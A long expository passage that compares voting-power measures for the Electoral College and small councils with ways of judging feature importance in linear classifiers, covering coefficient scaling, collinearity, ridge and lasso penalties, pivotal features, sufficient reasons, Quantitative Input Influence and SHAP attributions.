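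Ohio is no longer a swing state like Pennsylvania. In 2004 George W. Bush won it by about 2 points, and John Kerry would have become President if he had carried it. Ohio had 18 electors both in 2012, when Barack Obama won it by 3 points, and in 2016, when Donald Trump won it by 8. Trump won it by 11 in 2024. Georgia became a swing state while keeping its 16 electors. The Republican won it by about 8 points in 2012, and the Democrat won it by a fraction of a point in 2020. A list of elector counts would have shown neither change, because whether a state is a swing state depends on how its people vote. Likewise, a classifier's coefficients alone do not show which features vary enough to matter.

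### Banzhaf's case for the large states

The debate over the Electoral College has mostly been about individual citizens. A citizen's vote decides a presidential election if it decides the state and the state's electors decide the College, so the chance of casting a deciding vote is the product of the probabilities of those two events.

Banzhaf (1968), in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, calculated this product as if every vote were a coin flip. He concluded that the College favoured large states, and that a New Yorker had 3.312 times the voting power of a resident of Washington, D.C. Many people had believed that it favoured small states, since even the smallest gets three electors.

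His reasoning starts with small groups that must vote as a bloc. In a group of three, each person decides the bloc's vote when the other two disagree, which happens half the time. A 50% chance of controlling 3 votes is worth 1.5 votes, compared with 1 for a person voting alone. In a group of nine, each person decides the vote 27.3% of the time, which is worth 2.46 votes. As the group grows, each person's chance of deciding its vote falls, but more slowly than the bloc's number of votes rises.

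If a state's n voters choose by coin flip, the chance that the others split evenly and leave one voter to decide the state is about √(2/(πn)) when n is large. This chance is proportional to 1/√n, so a voter in a state with four times as many voters has half the chance of deciding it. New York then had about 74 times Alaska's population, so a New Yorker had about a ninth of an Alaskan's chance of swaying their own state. But New York had 43 electors to Alaska's 3, and Banzhaf calculated that the New Yorker had almost twice the Alaskan's power overall.

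### Do large states have closer elections?

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, accept the state-level part of this calculation. They find that under coin-flip voting, a linear function of a state's number of electors gives its power to within 10% for every state. They reject the square root, which requires elections in large states to be much closer in percentage terms than elections in small ones.

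An election would be extremely close if every voter chose by flipping a coin. About 16 million Californians voted for President in 2024, and that many coin flips would typically give a margin of a few thousand votes. Harris won the state by more than 3 million.

One landslide doesn't establish a general pattern, so the three researchers plotted the margin against the number of voters for every state in the presidential elections from 1960 to 2000. If everyone voted by coin flip, the margin would shrink in proportion to the number of voters raised to the power −0.5, whereas a power of 0 would mean that the margin was unrelated to size. The best fit was −0.16, a weak relation. They found similarly weak relations in elections to US state legislatures, the US House and Senate, and European parliaments.

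They then tested whether shared swings in opinion caused the mismatch. Using presidential results by congressional district, they shifted each year's votes to make the national result even, which removed national swings. They also reassigned the districts to states at random to break up any state or regional pattern. In these artificial elections the best fit was −0.494, almost exactly what coin flips predict. The result strongly suggests that Banzhaf's mathematics would be right for a country whose voters' opinions did not shift together.

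Without the square root, a voter's chance of deciding the state falls roughly as 1/n. In a state with ten times as many voters, each voter has about a tenth of the chance, but the state has about ten times as many electors, which makes up for it. Gelman and colleagues' estimates from election forecasts for 1952 to 1992 fit this account, with a vote's chance of being decisive hardly varying with the size of the state. Voters in the very smallest states had a slightly higher chance because every state gets at least three electors.

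### Judging the rule or the voters

Banzhaf had anticipated part of the criticism. He wrote that his measure describes the power that the rules and the population distribution give a citizen, not anyone's actual ability to affect a particular election. A Republican in a solidly Democratic state may be politically helpless, but Banzhaf attributed that to the free choices of the other citizens, and held that only inequalities that come from the rules count against the fairness of the system.

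*Voting in the European Union* likewise treats the Banzhaf index as a measure of potential power only. Penrose defended the assumption itself more boldly. In a passage that Felsenthal and Machover quote, he conceded that indifferent voters do not match the facts as people usually see them, but he thought that voting is more random than it appears to the voter because an elected representative's future decisions are so hard to predict.

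This defence answers the objection that California is safe fairly well. A constitution should outlast states' current political loyalties, and Ohio's changed within four years. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi agree, noting that nobody proposes giving Utah or Massachusetts extra electors for being far from the political centre.

The defence is weaker for the square-root rule. Gelman and colleagues found a weak link between the size of an electorate and the closeness of its elections in every electoral system they examined, so a constitution's designers could expect it without knowing which party any state will favour. Dennis Leech had argued that all combinations of votes deserve equal weight because every voter has the right to choose. Gelman and colleagues reply that voters can be treated equally without giving every combination equal weight. A model can give every voter the same odds and still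 make neighbours likely to agree.

*Standard Voting Power Indices Work* supports the indices with an experiment in which subjects held blocks of votes and bargained in supervised online chat rooms. The design removed most political forces other than vote trading. Two standard indices reflected the subjects' power, while the number of votes they held did not. But the experiment deliberately left out party loyalty, the force that makes California a safe state.

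*The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, 2002) notes that voting power indices "ultimately depend on statistical models of voting". One such model assumes equal odds of voting for either party, which doesn't show which states a campaign should visit. For the same reason, an analyst who wants to know which features decide a classifier's actual cases should sample each feature's values from the data.

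### The chance that one vote decides the election

Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, used a forecast to estimate the power of individual votes in the 2008 election. They took the polls available on 24 October, less than two weeks before election day, and simulated the election 10,000 times with national swings and separate errors for each state.

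For each state, they first counted how often its electors were necessary for a win. Within those simulations, they then calculated the chance of an exact tie in the state's popular vote. They multiplied the two to get the chance that one vote would decide the presidency.

The chance that a single vote would be decisive was highest in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, at about 1 in 10 million, compared with 1 in 60 million for an average American voter. California's electors had an 18% chance of being necessary, but if they were, the chance of a tie in the state was only 1 in 100 million. New Hampshire's electors had less than a 1% chance of being necessary, but if they were, the chance of a tie was 1 in 70,000. A vote in New Hampshire was therefore roughly fifty times as likely to be decisive as a vote in California.

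The forecaster pakremp repeated the calculation for every state on election day in 2016.

| State | Chance that its electors are necessary | Chance of a tie if they are | Chance that one vote decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | 4% | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Wisconsin | 10% | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| Pennsylvania | 17% | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| Ohio | 7% | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 20 million |
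| Texas | 11% | 1 in 90 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| California | 61% | 1 in 4 billion | 1 in 7 billion |

California is like the council member who votes yes 99% of the time. Its electors were necessary far more often than any other state's, yet a vote there had less than a thousandth of the power of a vote in Pennsylvania. Ohio had already fallen well behind Pennsylvania, although it had 18 electors to Pennsylvania's 20.

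Closeness matters so much because each further point away from an even split cuts the chance of a tie by a larger factor. Suppose a state has a million voters and the forecast error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the forecast gives each party 50% of the vote, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 75,000. If it gives one party 55%, the chance is about 1 in 300,000, and at 60% it is about 1 in 19 million. Doubling the number of voters would only halve each of these chances.

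An index that ignores this curve can be badly wrong. The Voter Impact Index, a public tool that scores US postal codes from 0 to 100, lowers the score linearly as the margin grows. A New Yorker reports a score of 44 in *It's all about the nonlinearity* (2026), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science. Harris won New York by 13 points, and the post estimates that a New York vote is about a hundredth as likely to decide the presidency as a swing-state vote. If Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania score 100 for the presidential race, New York should score about 1.

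The exact figures for safe states are unreliable. When Gelman and colleagues replaced the bell curve with one that gives surprising results more probability, the estimate for Washington, D.C. rose from 5 in 10^85 to 2 in 10^12, but the estimate for Ohio only fell from 3.4 to 3.1 in 100 million. The choice of curve hardly affects close states, and safe states have a negligible chance under either curve.

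*A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), by Toby Ord, presents a more general result that assumes only that the probability distribution of the vote share has a single peak. Unless the outcome is a foregone conclusion, one vote's chance of being decisive cannot be much lower than 1 divided by the number of voters. The proof covers elections with a single level, so it would apply to a national popular vote. The Electoral College has two levels, which is how a Californian's chance could be 1 in 7 billion even though the country has far fewer voters than that.

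### When states swing together

A recession or a scandal moves opinion in many states at once. To see how this affects voting power, suppose half the proposals before the council [4; 3, 2, 1, 1] are popular and half unpopular. Each member votes yes on a popular proposal with probability 0.9 and on an unpopular one with probability 0.1, so every member still votes yes half the time.

A is pivotal unless B, C and D all vote the same way. They now do so with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 0.73, so A is pivotal in 27% of cases, down from 75%. Each of the others is pivotal in 9%, down from 25%. Influence drops in the same proportion, to 0.135 for A and 0.045 for the others, because the council now decides most votes by wide margins. *Measuring Voting Power in Games with Correlated Votes Using Bahadur's Parametrisation* (Kaniovski and Das, 2014) simulates all possible voting games with up to six players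 and finds that both the Banzhaf and the Shapley–Shubik measures tend to overstate power when votes are positively correlated.

In that example, the members' ranking by power stays the same because they all lean the same way. States lean different ways, so a shared swing gives an advantage to the state in the middle. Suppose that A is the easiest member to persuade, followed by C, B and D, and that the five possible levels of support are equally common.

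| Members voting yes | Votes | Result | Pivotal members |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | fails | none |
| A | 3 | fails | B, C, D |
| A, C | 4 | passes | A, C |
| A, C, B | 6 | passes | A |
| all | 7 | passes | none |

The outcome always matches C's vote, even though C has only one of the seven votes. If we redraw each member's vote from its own voting record, C's influence is 0.20, A's and B's are 0.08 each, and D's is 0.04.

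Pennsylvania was in C's position in 2024. Adding up the electors from Trump's states, from his widest margin to his narrowest, gives 268 before Pennsylvania and 287 after it. Utah is far from that position. Gelman and colleagues point out that if a national election is close enough for Utah's electors to matter, Utah will almost certainly vote strongly Republican.

Redrawing votes independently also creates combinations that never occur. A's influence of 0.08 comes entirely from cases where A votes no and C votes yes, although C never supports a proposal that A opposes. The same is true of B and D, whose redrawn votes put them ahead of C. But every redraw of C's vote that changes the outcome produces a combination that does occur in the council.

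## A wage model: coefficients that depend on units and spread

Every state or council member votes yes or no, so one unit of change means the same thing for all of them. Most classifiers mix units such as years, dollars and counts, so the size of a coefficient depends partly on the unit chosen for its feature.

scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a tutorial from a widely used Python library for machine learning, shows the problem with a model of hourly wages. The data come from a 1985 US survey of 534 people. The features include years of education, years of work experience and age, along with yes-or-no features for such things as sex, union membership and occupation.

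The model predicts the base-10 logarithm of the wage, because a few people earn far more than the rest. Adding 0.1 to the prediction therefore raises the predicted wage by about 26%. The coefficient for education, 0.0547, means about 13% more pay per year of schooling. The tutorial mistakenly describes the coefficients as dollars per hour.

The table gives five of the coefficients. The standard deviation, a measure of how far values typically lie from their average, is calculated from the data for all 534 people.

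| Feature | Coefficient | Standard deviation | Coefficient × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a union member | −0.117 | 0.38 | −0.045 |
| Male | 0.091 | 0.50 | 0.045 |
| Education (years) | 0.055 | 2.6 | 0.143 |
| Experience (years) | 0.035 | 12.4 | 0.433 |
| Age (years) | −0.031 | 11.7 | −0.362 |

Union membership has the largest coefficient in the model. But its coefficient covers the full difference between members and non-members, while the coefficient for experience covers one year out of a possible 55. Multiplying each coefficient by its feature's standard deviation gives the typical amount by which that feature moves the prediction. By this measure, experience comes first, followed by age and education, with union membership far behind.

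This model is a regression, so it predicts a number rather than a class. To turn it into a classifier that picks out people who earn at least $10 an hour, we can subtract 1 (the logarithm of 10) from the intercept and check whether the model's output is zero or more. The coefficients stay the same, so whatever affects their size in the regression also affects it in the classifier. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) extends the use of coefficients as a measure of importance from linear regression to logistic regression, a common way of fitting a linear classifier. It assumes for both that the features are already on a standard scale.

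In a classifier, a feature's coefficient times its standard deviation measures how much the feature moves the score, not its influence. In the loan rule, income moved the score but had no influence.

### Units and starting points

The loan rule measured income in thousands of dollars. Here is the same applicant's income in three different units:

| Unit | Input | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
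| Dollars | 60,000 | 0.00005 | 3.0 |
| Thousands of dollars | 60 | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| Millions of dollars | 0.06 | 50 | 3.0 |

Measuring income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars multiplies its coefficient by 1,000 and divides its input by 1,000. The applicant's score is −0.5 whichever unit is used, and the lender refuses the loan. But switching from dollars to millions of dollars changes income's coefficient from the smallest in the rule to the largest, and its input from the largest to the smallest.

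Huber, Kovalerchuk and Recaido (2023) give a medical example in *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates*. Their imaginary rule for diagnosing cancer multiplies a tumour's size in square millimetres by 0.3 and its percentage growth by 0.5. These coefficients make growth appear to matter more, but measuring size in square centimetres changes the size coefficient to 30.

The size of an input also depends on where its scale starts. Suppose the wage model used year of birth instead of age. Someone aged 37 in 1985 was born in about 1948, so the input rises from 37 to 1948. The coefficient changes from −0.031 to +0.031, and the contribution changes from −1.1 to about +60, far larger than any other feature's. The intercept falls by about 61, so every prediction stays the same. Some activations inside language models are similarly large in almost every case.

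Nearly all of that 60 is a fixed amount. The contribution of a feature with average value m can be split in two:

w x = w m + w (x − m)

The first part, w m, is the same for everyone and acts as part of the intercept. Only the second part differs between cases. For year of birth, the second part has a standard deviation of just 0.36, the same as for age.

If a feature hardly varies, the second part is close to zero in most cases, however large the coefficient. If only one of the 534 people belonged to a union and the coefficient stayed at −0.117, the model would subtract 0.117 for everyone else. Lowering the intercept by 0.117 would have the same effect on them, and the coefficient times the standard deviation would be only 0.005. The account in the loan rule was the extreme case because it did not vary at all.

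### Choosing a common scale

The usual remedies all multiply the coefficient by some amount of change in the feature. They differ in which change they use.

One standard deviation is the most common choice, and software can apply it automatically, but it doesn't match the step from no to yes in a yes-or-no feature. If half the people are coded 1 and half 0, the standard deviation is 0.5, only half that step. *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations* (Gelman, 2007) therefore recommends using two standard deviations for numeric features and leaving yes-or-no features as they are. Both kinds of coefficient then correspond roughly to a change from a low value to a high one.

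His examples include a logistic regression that predicts whether a New York apartment has rodents. The coefficient for each physical defect in the apartment is 0.49, about the same as the 0.51 for a Hispanic household. After rescaling, the coefficient for defects rises to 1.47, nearly three times the one for a Hispanic household, because the number of defects varies widely.

A third option is the full range, from the lowest value in the data to the highest. For the wage model, the two methods give these figures:

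| Feature | Two standard deviations (yes-or-no features unscaled) | Full range |
|---|---|---|
| Not a union member | −0.117 | −0.117 |
| Male | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| Education | 0.286 | 0.875 |
| Experience | 0.867 | 1.925 |
| Age | −0.724 | −1.420 |

The full range depends on the two most extreme people. Experience runs from 0 to 55 years, but the middle half of the sample has between 8 and 26. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, warn that extreme values often depend on sample size. The full range is still useful for a classifier, because a feature cannot be pivotal in any case whose margin is larger than the feature's coefficient times its range.

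The analyst can also choose a change that matters in practice, such as four years of college. One such method comes from Grace and Bollen (2005), *Interpreting the Results from Multiple Regression and Structural Equation Models*. *Interpreting Effects of Categorical Predictors*, a set of slides on the method, calls it "relevant range" standardisation and stresses that the investigator must choose the range. This makes the method hard to automate, but readers can see the choice and dispute it.

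Even after scaling, the coefficients of yes-or-no features cannot always be compared directly. The wage model has one such feature for each of six occupations, and exactly one of them is 1 for each person. Adding 1 to all six coefficients and subtracting 1 from the intercept changes no prediction, but it raises the coefficient for managers from 0.09 to 1.09, by far the largest in the model. Between two releases of scikit-learn's tutorial, the printed occupation coefficients all shift by the same 0.00005. Only the differences between occupation coefficients are meaningful. The difference between managers and service workers is 0.18, so a change of occupation can move the prediction more than union membership does, although no occupation's original coefficient is as large as the one for union membership.

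### The objection to standardised coefficients

Statisticians have criticised standardised coefficients for decades. According to the University of Virginia Library's *The Shortcomings of Standardized Regression Coefficients*, the main complaint is that they mix up the relationship between two variables with how much the variables vary in the sample. The University of Notre Dame's *Structural Coefficients in Recursive Models/Evils of Standardization* compares two hypothetical populations with identical raw coefficients but substantially different standardised ones.

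Suppose an employer applied the wage model to staff who nearly all left school at the same age, so that education had a standard deviation of 0.5 years instead of 2.6. The standardised coefficient for education would fall from 0.143 to 0.027, below that of union membership in the survey, even though a year of schooling would still add 13% to the predicted wage. Baguley adds that researchers tend to read standardised figures as if they described the whole population, so anything that distorts the spread of the sample can mislead them.

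Gelman accepts that standardising does not allow comparisons between data sets or show causes. He defends it as a routine starting point, with the standardised coefficients printed next to the originals, because the usual alternative is to use whatever units the data file contains.

The objection is decisive when comparing whether education pays better in one country than in another, but much weaker when asking which features separate the cases a classifier actually handles, because that answer should depend on the cases. Georgia's influence on presidential elections rose while its number of electors stayed the same, and a good measure of influence should reflect that change.

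### Age and experience

The wage model's coefficient for age is negative, even though wages in the data rise with age. According to scikit-learn, the coefficient compares people of different ages who have the same education and experience, while a plot of wages against age lets everything else vary.

This survey can include hardly any such people. In every record that the tutorial prints, age equals education plus experience plus 6, and the averages for all 534 people fit the same formula to within 0.01 of a year. Whoever compiled the data apparently calculated experience as years since leaving school, assuming that everyone started school at six and has worked since leaving.

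This lets the three features trade coefficients. Add any number t to the coefficient for age, subtract t from those for education and experience, and subtract 6t from the intercept. The changes cancel for everyone who fits the formula. The following versions of the model therefore make practically the same predictions for the people in the survey:

| Version | Age | Experience | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
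| As fitted | −0.031 | 0.035 | 0.055 |
| Age set to zero | 0 | 0.004 | 0.024 |
| Experience set to zero | 0.004 | 0 | 0.020 |

The standardised ranking was just as arbitrary. Experience scored almost ten times as much as union membership in the fitted version, but with the coefficient for age set to zero, experience scores 0.051 and union membership 0.045.

The versions do give different predictions for people who don't fit the formula. Suppose an employer enters actual years of work for someone who spent ten years raising children. That person is ten years older than the formula implies, so the fitted version halves the predicted wage, while the version without age doesn't reduce it.

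The data do determine how the predicted wage responds to changes that people in the survey could go through. A year of work adds a year to both age and experience, which raises the predicted wage by about 1%. One more year of school at a given age means one less year of experience, so the gain is about 5%, not the 13% that the education coefficient suggests. On this basis, ten more years of work go with 10% higher pay and four more years of school with 20%, while union members earn 31% more than otherwise similar non-members. Union membership again makes the largest difference of the three, although forty years of work would make a larger one. None of these figures need be a causal effect. As scikit-learn points out, abler people may both stay in school longer and earn more.

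The tutorial tests how stable the coefficients are by fitting the model 25 times, each time leaving out a different fifth of the people. In some fits, experience has a positive coefficient and age a negative one, and in the others the signs are reversed. This is probably because only a few people in the survey break the formula, and the fits differ depending on whether they include those people. Removing age from the model makes the coefficient for experience much steadier.

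### Measuring the instability

Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, give the standard formula for this effect. With features scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the variance of a coefficient from sample to sample is at least roughly

(noise variance ÷ number of cases) × 1 / (1 − R²)

where R² is the share of that feature's variation that the other features can predict. The last factor is the variance inflation factor. If the other features predict 90% of the variation, the factor is 10, which many analysts treat as a sign of serious trouble. At 99.99% it is 10,000, and it would take 10,000 times as many cases to make up for the overlap.

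They found a factor of about that size in a model that uses 81 features of a material's chemical composition to predict the temperature at which it becomes superconducting. The feature with that factor, an average of atomic radius, also had one of the largest coefficients in the model. Two other features, the ordinary and geometric means of atomic mass, measure nearly the same thing and are related to the temperature in the same direction, but their coefficients had opposite signs.

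When the data increased to 200 cases per feature, the coefficients hardly varied between samples and the model predicted new materials about as well as the ones it had been fitted to, but the opposite signs remained. Opposite signs can be useful for prediction, since one feature may help by cancelling noise in another, but they do not mean that the two kinds of average have opposite physical effects.

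Overlap also undermines the standard deviation as a common scale. Gelman cites the statistician Johan Bring's objection that a coefficient describes a change with the other features held fixed, while the ordinary standard deviation lets them all vary. Among people with the same education and experience, age has almost no spread, so a change of 11.7 years is not a reasonable comparison. Bring instead uses the spread that remains once the other features are fixed. University of Houston's *Which variables have the biggest effect* shows that this ranks features in the same order as their t-statistics, which are the coefficients divided by their standard errors. An unstable coefficient therefore ranks lower, even if it is large.

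### How penalties divide a shared coefficient

Analysts often stabilise a model with regularisation, which adds a penalty for large coefficients to the quantity that the fitting procedure minimises. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, while the lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values.

Suppose two features are identical in every case, and the best prediction requires their coefficients to add up to 6. Without a penalty, any pair with that total is equally good. The penalties distinguish between them:

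| Coefficients | Ridge penalty | Lasso penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and −4 | 116 | 14 |
| 6 and 0 | 36 | 6 |
| 3 and 3 | 18 | 6 |

Ridge and lasso penalties both discourage giving two identical features coefficients of opposite signs. Ridge regression divides the total coefficient equally between them, so each appears half as important as it would alone. The lasso penalty is the same for every split without a negative coefficient. When the features differ slightly, the lasso tends to keep one and set the other's coefficient to zero, and a small change in the data can change which one it keeps.

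scikit-learn's results follow this pattern. With a ridge penalty, age and experience both have small positive coefficients, and the predictions are about as good as before. With a lasso penalty, one of the two drops out, but their coefficients vary a lot between resampled fits. A zero from the lasso therefore does not show that a feature is unrelated to the outcome, only that it adds little to the features that remain.

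Ridge coefficients are steadier, but they depend on the strength of the penalty. Sharma and colleagues report that the pattern of coefficients can change drastically while prediction quality barely changes. As the penalty becomes very strong, each coefficient becomes proportional to its feature's own correlation with the outcome, regardless of the other features.

### Why scale matters more under a penalty

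The choice of unit can change predictions only when the model is fitted with a penalty on its coefficients. In the loan rule, income needs a coefficient of 0.05 if it is measured in thousands of dollars, which adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to a ridge penalty. If income is measured in millions of dollars, the coefficient is 50 and adds 2,500. A penalty of the same strength would barely shrink the first coefficient but would severely shrink the second.

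Units also affect how much each correlated feature contributes. If the numbers for one of the two identical features were ten times as large, a light ridge penalty would give that feature about 99% of their combined contribution instead of half.

Analysts usually standardise the features first for this reason, but the method of scaling still matters. Larsson and Wallin fitted the lasso to several data sets after dividing each feature either by its standard deviation or by its largest absolute value. In one data set, on chemical compounds called triazines, the five features with the largest coefficients under the first method all had coefficients of zero under the second. *Guidelines for LASSO and derivatives use under different dependence and scale structures* (2025) warns that standardising features one at a time can also lead the lasso to select the wrong features when the features depend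 on each other.

Yes-or-no features are especially sensitive because one that has the same value in almost every case can improve only a few predictions, while its coefficient gets the same penalty as any other. For example, suppose two unrelated features both have a true coefficient of 1, in 1,000 cases without noise. One is split evenly between 0 and 1, and the other is 1 in 99% of cases. By Larsson and Wallin's formulas, a ridge penalty of strength 100 gives them coefficients of 0.71 and 0.09 without rescaling. A lasso penalty of strength 10 gives 0.96 and zero. A reader would conclude that the second feature hardly matters, even for the 1% of people whose scores it changes by a point.

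Dividing each feature by its standard deviation makes the two ridge coefficients equal. Making the lasso coefficients equal requires dividing by the variance instead. When the data are noisy, both corrections make coefficients estimated from very few cases vary more from sample to sample, because they weaken the penalty on those coefficients.

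## An income classifier: which feature decides one person's result

Standardised coefficients rank features by how much they usually move the score. The top-ranked feature may not be the one that most affects a particular person's score, even when all the features have the same range.

Rocha Filho, Rocha and colleagues (2024), in *Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option*, give an example with two features that each run from 0 to 1:

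score = −0.8 x_1 + 2 x_2 + 0.05

In the example case, x_1 is 0.0526 and x_2 is 0.3, which gives a score of 0.608 and a positive class. x_2 has the larger coefficient and the larger input, and it contributes 0.6 to the score while x_1 contributes −0.04. But no allowed value of x_2 would change the class. Lowering x_2 to 0 still leaves a score of 0.008, and raising it moves the score further from zero. Raising x_1 above about 0.81 changes the class, so x_1 is the only pivotal feature.

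Such cases are rare under this rule. If the two features are independent and evenly spread, x_1 is the only pivotal feature in about 2% of cases and x_2 is the only one in 59%. Over all cases, x_2 has an influence of 0.26 and x_1 has 0.13. So x_2, which has the larger coefficient, is more influential overall, as the theorem on evenly spread features guarantees, but it cannot affect this person's result.

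### The flip test

A short calculation finds the pivotal features in any case. Changing x_i by an amount d changes the score by w_i d, so the score reaches zero when

d = −score / w_i

The feature is pivotal only if x_i + d lies within its range. (A positive case has to go slightly past that point, because a score of exactly zero still counts as positive.)

| Feature | Change needed | Value needed | Within 0 to 1? |
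|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 | −0.608 / −0.8 = 0.76 | 0.81 | yes |
| x_2 | −0.608 / 2 = −0.304 | −0.004 | no |

The same formula gave the income of 70 that the refused loan applicant would have needed. If a feature takes only whole numbers, its value has to move to the next whole number past the calculated one. The applicant needed a third of a missed payment fewer, which in practice means one fewer missed payment.

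We can also run the test by comparing the margin with each feature's reach, the most that the feature could move the score towards the other class. x_1 can rise by 0.947, so its reach is 0.8 × 0.947 = 0.758. x_2 can fall by only 0.3, so its reach is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The margin is 0.608, so x_1 can change the class on its own but x_2 can't. Despite its larger coefficient, x_2 has the smaller reach because its value is already close to the end of its range.

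Främling (2023), in *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*, proposes reporting two numbers for each feature, importance and utility. Importance is the share of the output's full range that the feature can cover, and utility is how favourable the feature's current value is on a scale from 0 to 1. In this example x_1 has an importance of 0.29 and a utility of 0.95, while x_2 has 0.71 and 0.30. Identifying the pivotal feature requires both numbers, because their product is the feature's reach as a share of the full range.

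The flip test is reliable only if the ranges are accurate. If x_2 could fall to −0.01, it would be pivotal too, and an analyst who takes the ranges from a small sample could easily miss this.

### Sufficient reasons

Rocha Filho and colleagues explain a case by finding a set of features whose present values guarantee the class, whatever values the other features take within their ranges. Such a set is a sufficient reason, and it is minimal if removing any feature would lose the guarantee. In the example, x_1 alone is a sufficient reason, because the score cannot fall below 0.008 while x_1 stays at 0.0526. The feature x_2 alone is not, because the score could fall to −0.15 while x_2 stays at 0.3.

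An analyst can find the shortest sufficient reason for a linear classifier's result by letting features vary, adding one feature at a time from the smallest reach to the largest, as long as their combined reach stays within the margin. The features that remain fixed are the shortest sufficient reason.

Rocha Filho and colleagues use a logic solver instead, because their classifier has a third possible answer. When a score is too close to zero, the classifier rejects the case and passes it to a specialist. A sufficient reason for a rejection has to keep the score within a band, so it must prevent the score from going either above or below that band. On six data sets, their method was up to 286 times faster than Anchors, an earlier method that checks only inputs near the case and so cannot guarantee its explanations.

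A sufficient reason can explain a result that no single feature could change. Suppose all four members of the council [4; 3, 2, 1, 1] vote yes. The proposal gets 7 votes and would still pass if any one member voted no, so nobody is pivotal. The result has four minimal sufficient reasons: A together with any one of the others, or B, C and D together.

### Redrawing features in the Adult data

Many real cases resemble that unanimous vote. In a 2016 paper on algorithmic transparency, Datta and colleagues studied the Adult data set, an extract from the US census that researchers often use to test classifiers. The task is to use features such as age, education, occupation, marital status and capital gains to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

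The Quantitative Input Influence method uses the random redraw to measure a feature's influence on one person's class as well as on a group's rate of positive decisions. For one person, this influence is the chance that a redraw changes that person's class. In the two-feature example, the chance is 0.19 for x_1 and zero for x_2.

They evaluated 19,537 people and found that for more than half of them, every feature had zero influence. They do not name the classifier they used for this count. In a linear classifier, it would mean that most people's margins were too large for a change in any single feature to alter the result.

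The paper uses a classifier that gives a positive result only to people who are both old and on a high income to illustrate the problem. A young person on a low income would still get a negative result if one feature changed, but a positive one if both did. With each feature coded as 0 or 1, the rule is x_1 + x_2 − 2 ≥ 0, which is equivalent to the voting rule of a two-member council that requires unanimity.

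Datta and colleagues therefore redraw sets of features together. They take all the new values for a set from one randomly chosen person, so the combination is one that really occurs. They then divide the set's joint influence among its features using the Shapley value, which averages each feature's contribution over the orders in which features can be redrawn, as the Shapley–Shubik index does for voters. Suppose a quarter of people are both old and on a high income. For the young person on a low income, redrawing both features changes the class a quarter of the time and redrawing either one alone never does, so age and income each receive 1/8.

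The Shapley value is the only way of dividing joint influence that meets three conditions: features with identical effects get identical shares, the shares add up to the total, and a feature gets a larger share in a situation where it adds more. These conditions are reasonable, but the result is not a guide to action because, as the authors point out, the Shapley and Banzhaf measures do not account for which changes are possible or desirable.

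They used the method to write reports for individuals. "Mr. X" was 23, had never married, had left school in the 11th grade and had capital gains of $14,344. The classifier put him in the low-income class, although only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 belong to it. His marital status, family relationship and education counted most against him. "Mr. Y" had gains of $41,310 and only a preschool education, but his job in farming or fishing counted most against him, and his education had little effect.

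Both reports come from decision forests, which are non-linear models that combine many decision trees. The paper's ranking of features over the whole data set, in which marital status came first, also comes from decision forests. These results show what the method can find in a complicated model, but they are not evidence about linear classifiers.

### Removing gender from the inputs

In the paper's one experiment on a linear classifier, Datta and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the Adult data, once with gender as an input and once without.

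| Measure | Gender is an input | Gender is not an input |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of gender | 0.036 | 0 |
| Correlation of gender with the prediction | 0.218 | 0.215 |
| Mutual information between them | 0.045 | 0.043 |
| Disparity between men and women | 0.286 | 0.295 |

Mutual information measures how much can be learned about one variable from another. Only the redraw, not mutual information or correlation, shows whether the classifier has access to gender, because it breaks the link between gender and the other features. The study's three non-linear models showed the same pattern, with an influence of 0.012 to 0.044 when gender was an input and zero when it was not.

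Gender's influence is only 0.036 partly because about two thirds of the people in the data are men, so a random redraw often returns the same gender. Switching the recorded gender every time would change roughly 8% of decisions, if we average the rates for men and women.

Removing gender did not reduce the disparity, because other features carry much of the same information, such as the relationship feature, whose values include "husband" and "wife". An influence of zero therefore shows that the classifier does not use gender directly, but it does not show that men and women get similar results. Datta and colleagues leave the question of when using such substitutes is discrimination to law and policy.

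### SHAP attributions for a linear score

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, is the most widely used tool for explaining one person's result. Like Datta and colleagues' method, it uses Shapley values, but people often apply it to a model's score instead of its decision.

Calculating a Shapley value requires a value function, a rule that assigns a number to every set of features. SHAP uses the average output when the features in the set keep this person's values and the rest vary. Let m_i be the mean of feature i. If the features are independent, the average linear score for a set S is

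b + (sum of w_i x_i for features in S) + (sum of w_i m_i for all other features)

Adding feature i to the set replaces w_i m_i with w_i x_i. The average score therefore changes by the same amount whichever features are already in the set, so averaging over the orders makes no difference. The attribution is

w_i (x_i − m_i)

Främling and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) both give this formula, which measures a feature's contribution relative to the average case, as in the earlier loan example.

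With feature means of 0.5, the attributions in the two-feature example are −0.8 × (0.0526 − 0.5) = 0.358 for x_1 and 2 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.4 for x_2. Adding them to the average score of 0.65 gives the example's score, 0.65 + 0.358 − 0.4 = 0.608.

Främling objects to treating these attributions as a measure of importance because they depend on the comparison group. For example, a course raises or lowers a student's weighted average grade only relative to the other students chosen for comparison.

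### Explaining the score or the decision

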